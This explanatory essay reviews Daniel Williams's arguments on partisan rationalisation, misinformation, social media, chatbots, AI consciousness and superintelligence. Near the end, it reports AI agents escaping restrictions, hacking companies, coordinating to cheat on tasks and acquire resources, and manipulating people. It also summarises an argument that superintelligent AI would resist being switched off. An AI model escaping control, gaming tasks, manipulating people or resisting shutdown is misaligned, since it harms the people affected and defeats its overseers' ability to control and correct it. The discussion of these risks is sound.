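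His own defence begins with a different sort of experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people a position to argue for, as in debating competitions. The participants' beliefs soon shift towards that position. This is the strongest evidence he has, because random assignment ensures that people's earlier beliefs don't determine which position they have a motive to believe. He adds that supporters of a party want it to win, so he expects them to act as its unpaid press secretaries without realising it.

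Williams argues that partisans change their minds when the facts are clear because, like good press secretaries, they don't deny what everyone can see. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans in one study came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but they disagreed over whether the number was high and why there were no weapons. The theory also explains why partisans often believe frightening things, such as exaggerated accounts of the dangers their party promises to fight, whereas wishful thinking would lead them to more comforting beliefs.

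Other parts of the defence are weaker. Williams asks why anyone who wanted the truth would trust such obviously biased sources, but the bias isn't obvious to their audiences. He reports in his article on rationalisations that Fox News's mostly Republican viewers consider it reliable and unbiased. He can reply that they trust it because they want to, but that is the point in dispute. In both earlier papers, he also used as evidence a finding that partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side. He now acknowledges in a footnote that this finding fits poorly with the new theory, since an advocate should want to know what the opposition is saying.

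The debating experiments make it likely that taking sides biases belief to some extent. They can't show how much ordinary political disagreement arises this way, and Williams ends by asking researchers to measure the strength of the effect instead of arguing about whether it exists.

### The quarrel over misinformation

If people go looking for justifications, removing the false ones won't remove the demand, and the radio host still has plenty of true material to use. This reasoning led Williams from his academic work to a public argument that misinformation is more a symptom than a cause. He made the case to Nautilus in 2022 and then in essays for the Boston Review and for the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British organisation that publishes philosophy for a general audience. He cites a finding that fits this argument well, in which fact-checkers persuaded partisans that a claim flattering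 to their party was false, but the partisans supported the party as much as before.

In the Boston Review, Williams criticized Sander van der Linden's *Foolproof*, which compares misinformation to a virus. Columbia Journalism Review's *Sander van der Linden on vaccinating against misinformation* covers van der Linden's proposed vaccine, "prebunking", which is showing people weakened examples of misleading content beforehand so that they learn to resist the real thing. The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire in the 1960s, and Williams calls van der Linden its most influential modern proponent.

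Williams thinks it is wrong to compare misinformation to a virus, because people don't seek out viruses the way they seek out misinformation. The games meant to inoculate people against misinformation have problems too. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on these games in 2023 and found that players became more likely to call headlines false, including true ones, without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones.

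Williams also sees a dilemma in choosing between narrow and broad definitions of misinformation. Researchers can identify misinformation fairly objectively if they define it narrowly, but then it is rare. Under a broad definition it is widespread, including in respectable newspapers, but someone with political opinions of their own must decide which true statements are misleading.

The claim that misinformation is rare rests on estimates that it makes up about 1–5% of news exposure. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2020) estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' total media consumption, or roughly 1% of the news they consumed. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that fake news sources supplied about 5% of the political links that a panel of American Twitter users saw during the 2016 election, with 1% of the users accounting for 80% of the exposure. Both teams identified fake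 news using lists of disreputable sites, so they missed falsehoods that came from politicians or mainstream outlets. The figures cover only the United States over a few years, and a small share of exposure doesn't guarantee a small effect.

Ullrich Ecker, van der Linden and other colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that misinformation is a serious threat to democracy. They start with facts that the evidence puts beyond reasonable doubt: the Holocaust happened, Covid vaccines have saved millions of lives, and there was no widespread fraud in the 2020 American presidential election. Researchers who call the opposite claims false aren't merely expressing their politics.

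Williams can agree with all of that, because his worry about neutrality concerns selective truths. The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology. He thinks one-sided content is common and harmful, but he objects to treating it as something experts can detect the way they detect a virus. The factual disagreement is over how far false content changes what people believe and do, and how far it serves people who had already made up their minds.

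Allen and two colleagues estimated in 2024 that Facebook posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did far less to discourage Covid vaccination than accurate or unflagged posts that raised doubts about the vaccines. The unflagged posts had an estimated 46 times the effect, mostly because many more people saw them. This supports Williams's view that outright falsehood is a small part of the problem. But it also suggests that what people happen to read can change what they intend to do, which is closer to van der Linden's view.

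The claim that Trump won the 2020 election is the hardest case for Williams. It counts as misinformation even on the narrowest definition, yet it was widespread. Because it came from the president, a count of visits to fake news sites would largely miss it. Williams's theory explains why so many Republicans were ready to believe it. But most losing parties' voters would like to think they had won, and they don't usually storm the legislature, as some of Trump's supporters did in January 2021 after being told for two months that the election had been stolen.

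## What does he argue in Conspicuous Cognition about social media and AI?

Conspicuous Cognition covers philosophy, psychology, evolution, politics and AI. The name looks like a play on "conspicuous consumption", the economist Thorstein Veblen's phrase for spending money to be seen spending it. That would suit Williams, who thinks people hold some beliefs for their effect on others. He calls it a "reader-supported publication" and offers free and paid subscriptions. According to its entry in Sidestack, a newsletter directory, paying readers get the full archive and some extra posts for $8 a month or $80 a year.

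AI became a regular subject in the summer of 2025. In early September, Williams (2025) published a ten-week syllabus and reading list on the philosophy of AI in *Conspicuous Cognition*. Its questions include whether computers can think and feel, and whether superintelligent machines (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) will cause human extinction. Eleven days later, he posted the first of his "AI Sessions", recorded conversations with Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre. In the first, they discussed whether AI is a normal technology or a "superintelligent alien species".

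Among later guests, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued against AI consciousness, while Robert Long, who runs a research nonprofit on the welfare of AI systems, argued for taking the possibility very seriously. In March 2026, Williams and Shevlin discussed whether it was time to start panicking about AI. Shevlin said the time to panic was five years ago. Williams answered that panic is productive only if it rests on an accurate understanding of what is happening, which he thinks much of the debate lacks. He had already made a similar complaint about the alarm over social media.

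### Did social media break America?

In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Williams argues against what he calls the "wrecking ball" narrative, in which Facebook, Twitter and YouTube destroyed Americans' shared sense of reality. He admits the timing is suspicious, since the platforms launched between 2004 and 2006 and experts were writing about a "post-truth" age by 2016. But he doubts there was ever a golden age before them. A 1964 study estimated that roughly 70% of voters couldn't say which party controlled Congress. The political scientist Joe Uscinski and colleagues found no rise in conspiracy theorising in four separate analyses.

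He thinks that over recent decades polarisation has become very high, trust in institutions has become low, and conspiracy theories have come to matter much more among leading politicians, especially Trump. But polarisation was growing long before Facebook existed, as the parties realigned over civil rights, and partisan talk radio and cable news also predate Facebook.

Levi Boxell and colleagues measured affective polarisation, roughly how much people dislike the opposing parties, in twelve rich countries over four decades. It rose most in the United States, but it fell in half of the countries even as social media spread. In an earlier study, Boxell found that polarisation between 1996 and 2016 had grown most among older Americans, who were the least likely to use social media.

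The comparison shows that social media isn't enough to polarise a country, but it could still make things worse in a country already prone to polarisation. Williams's preferred explanation for much of the trouble is the "diploma divide". Graduates have moved towards the Democrats and white voters without degrees towards the Republicans, many of whom now regard universities, science and the press as belonging to the other side. Other countries have this divide too, but Williams follows the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins in saying that America's two-party system and partisan hostility amplify it there. A critic could argue that the same conditions amplify Facebook's effects.

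He also argues that social media can't easily explain why the worst problems are on the American right, because the platforms don't run different algorithms for liberals and conservatives. This argument is weak, since the same algorithm can affect the two groups differently.

The experiments are better evidence. Before the 2020 election, a team led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow studied nearly 20,000 people on Facebook and more than 15,000 on Instagram, and had a randomly chosen group of them switch off their accounts for six weeks. The effects on polarisation, turnout, opinions of the candidates and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. In related experiments that academics ran with Meta, which owns both platforms, some users saw fewer like-minded sources, no reshared posts, or a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. People with the chronological feed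 spent much less time on the platforms, and people without reshared posts saw much less political news. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

Williams concedes several limits to this evidence. The experiments covered two platforms for about three months, after Meta had changed its moderation and design in response to criticism. Some social scientists also dispute the methods. In an earlier experiment, people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became slightly less polarised. Nobody can remove the platforms from a whole society for years to see what happens.

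That last limit seems the most serious. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still has friends, newspapers and a president who use it. If the platforms helped certain politicians succeed, those politicians affect everyone in the experiment, including people who deactivated their accounts. We can therefore learn little from the results about conspiracy theories among politicians, one of the few things Williams considers new.

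He soon gave the platforms a larger role in his account. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, Williams (2025) calls social media a democratising technology. Editors and broadcasters used to keep many popular opinions out of public debate. By removing these gatekeepers, he argues, the platforms revealed and normalised opinions that people already had. The full title asks whether social media is instead giving us democracy "good and hard", after H. L. Mencken's joke that the common people know what they want and deserve to get it that way.

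In a later essay, which the Ukrainian site Hvylya quotes, Williams writes that social media helped populists because it exposed voters to popular opinions that elites didn't share, including xenophobia, and made it easier for people who held those opinions to organise.

This fits the deactivation results because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A man who has always disliked immigrants may learn online that millions agree with him, and start saying what he thinks and voting accordingly. But if so, social media did help populism rise, and "scapegoating" seems the wrong word for blaming it.

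### Chatbots and expert opinion

In March 2026 Williams argued that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are having the opposite effect. He calls them "technocratising", meaning that they shift influence over public opinion towards experts. According to AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, he thinks they do this by delivering expert opinion in a form that people want to engage with.

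The form of a chatbot's answers may matter more than their content. Hardly anyone reads a public health agency's report on vaccines, even though it is freely available, but a chatbot will answer a worried parent's exact question at midnight, as well as any follow-up questions.

Williams builds on an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who calls LLMs an "epistemically converging" technology. Hvylya reports that Matthews means LLMs bring people's pictures of reality closer together, whereas social media had driven them apart. Williams also compares LLMs to a proposal by Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who thought the modern world was too big for citizens to understand from their own experience. About a century ago, Lippmann wanted "intelligence bureaus" to assemble the facts by scientific methods and explain them to the public and policymakers. Hvylya reports that Williams says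 in the essay that commercial chatbots are realising Lippmann's idea "in a form he could never have imagined".

The argument works best for people who sincerely want an answer. Williams's own theory of the marketplace of rationalizations implies that many people want a justification instead, and a chatbot can supply one. Someone who types "give me the best evidence that the election was stolen" may get a more fluent case than any radio host could offer. If one company's chatbot refuses such requests, a competitor has a reason to build one that accepts them. AI companies could adapt their chatbots' slant to their users, as American newspapers adapted theirs to their readers.

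Convergence could also do harm if it succeeds. Experts make mistakes, and Williams himself counts the Iraq war and the financial crisis of 2007–08 among the disasters that elite errors helped cause. If most people get their opinions from the same few models, they will share the models' mistakes, and fewer dissenters will be left to notice them. A company can also change how its model answers millions of people overnight, and it may have shareholders, which Lippmann's bureaus would not have had.

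### Could the chatbots be conscious?

On some questions, such as AI consciousness, there is no expert consensus for a chatbot to pass on. In a May 2026 episode with Shevlin, Williams said he understands why people should defer to vaccine and climate researchers, who can point to successful predictions and interventions. But he couldn't see what similar record would entitle a consciousness researcher to overrule someone who thinks a dog is conscious.

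They were discussing the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had spent three days talking to Claude and decided it was conscious. Shevlin put the probability that any leading AI system is conscious at 5–10%. Williams said 20%. He attributed most of that to general uncertainty about consciousness and to his computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on the computations a system performs and not on what it is made of. The models' intelligence raises his estimate slightly. He reasons that if consciousness evolved, it must help animals do things they couldn't do otherwise, so a machine that does those things is a good candidate for consciousness.

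Shevlin questioned this reasoning by citing experiments that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene describes. When researchers flash two numbers too faintly for people to see consciously, people can still guess which is bigger at well above chance. When the researchers flash two sums instead, such as 2 + 7 and 9 + 3, people do no better than chance. Humans therefore seem to need consciousness for arithmetic, but a pocket calculator doesn't. Shevlin concludes that such links between consciousness and ability may only reflect how human brains happen to work. Williams's argument works only if there is some ability that no system could have without consciousness, and nobody has identified one.

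Seth and two other consciousness researchers, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, went much further in *Nature* in 2026. They argued that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume it isn't. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, objects that they define intelligence as "performing functions", so every AI ability a cognitive scientist could measure counts as intelligence. On that definition, it is hard to see what an AI system could do that would be evidence of consciousness. This objection helps Williams's case, since he told Shevlin that he disagrees with Seth about separating intelligence and consciousness so sharply.

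Williams and Shevlin also disagreed about whether it would be wrong to build conscious machines that love being our servants. Shevlin compared them to the house elves in Harry Potter. He thinks designing a mind to want only service closes off most of the ways it could have flourished, and he likens this to brainwashing. Williams replied that brainwashing overrides desires a mind already has, whereas an AI system has no earlier desires to override. He added that human lives aren't poorer for lacking interests that humans never had.

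This is a good reply to the charge of brainwashing, but it doesn't deal with another of Shevlin's examples, a caste of humans engineered from scratch to be happy in servitude. They have no earlier desires either, and Shevlin still finds the idea disturbing. Williams suspects that such reactions come from the history of human slavery and may fade once people live with real AI servants.

### Tools that serve people too well

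In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an October 2025 essay based on a ten-minute speech, Williams had already worried about what such servants would do to the people they serve. He expects the biggest effects of AI to come from superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well. He describes two failures of imagination in how people think about AI. Some discuss it only as a source of more misinformation, biased decisions and lost privacy, as if society would otherwise stay much the same. Others imagine an alien species that will threaten human survival.

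Williams warns that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, could remove the "glue" that holds human solidarity and cooperation together. People now depend on one another for income, care, company and advice, which gives them a reason to keep promises and put up with each other's faults. That reason would weaken if machines supplied all of this. A lonely widower (not Williams's example) might sensibly prefer an AI companion that never tires of his stories, but his neighbours would then lose someone who needed them. A government that could get its soldiers and revenue from machines would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

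One could object that people also value each other's company for its own sake, since billionaires can buy almost any service and still marry and have friends. But they buy those services from other people, so even they have always needed others. Williams calls his story speculative, and it is hard to think of a historical case that would test it.

He rejects the picture of AI as an alien species because he thinks it anthropomorphises the technology. Presumably he means that natural selection shaped species to compete for territory and survival, but a tool has no such history. He also doesn't think AI's abilities will be humanlike. Humans are "just one species of African ape", he writes, and the range of possible intelligences is vastly wider.

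The best-known case for extinction, however, doesn't depend on AI having humanlike motives. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and that present methods will very likely give them the wrong goals. Such a system wouldn't need to hate people to be dangerous, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who can switch the system off.

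AI companies are also building agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, because customers want them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of them had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. A similar incident with Anthropic's AI, also in July, involved manipulating people. These incidents are far from extinction, but they count against the view that advanced AI will remain a set of tools.

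By November 2026 Williams was warning other sceptics about the limits of their case. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), he considers three predictions: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He calls the people who make these predictions "crazy" affectionately, and he thinks the evidence for their views is better than their critics admit.

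Part of it concerns the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. This length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, more than tripling each year. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, growing eight to sixteen times longer each year. He also cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, announced that same week by a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude. In July 2025, AI got a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025.

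Williams still describes himself as drawn to "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts that the transformation will be as fast or as large as some predict. One of his reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so such predictions should start with a low probability. But a low starting probability doesn't justify ignoring them. To use invented numbers, if someone starts at 1% and then sees evidence that is twenty times as likely if the predictions are true as if they are false, Bayes' theorem raises the probability to about 17%, which is alarmingly high for the largest upheaval in human history. Williams says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the possibility of being wrong should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

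This is less of a reversal than the title suggests. He was already criticising people for underestimating AI in October 2025, and he still disputes the speed and scale. None of the three predictions is that AI will escape human control, so someone could accept all three and still expect the main problems to come from AI that follows human instructions.
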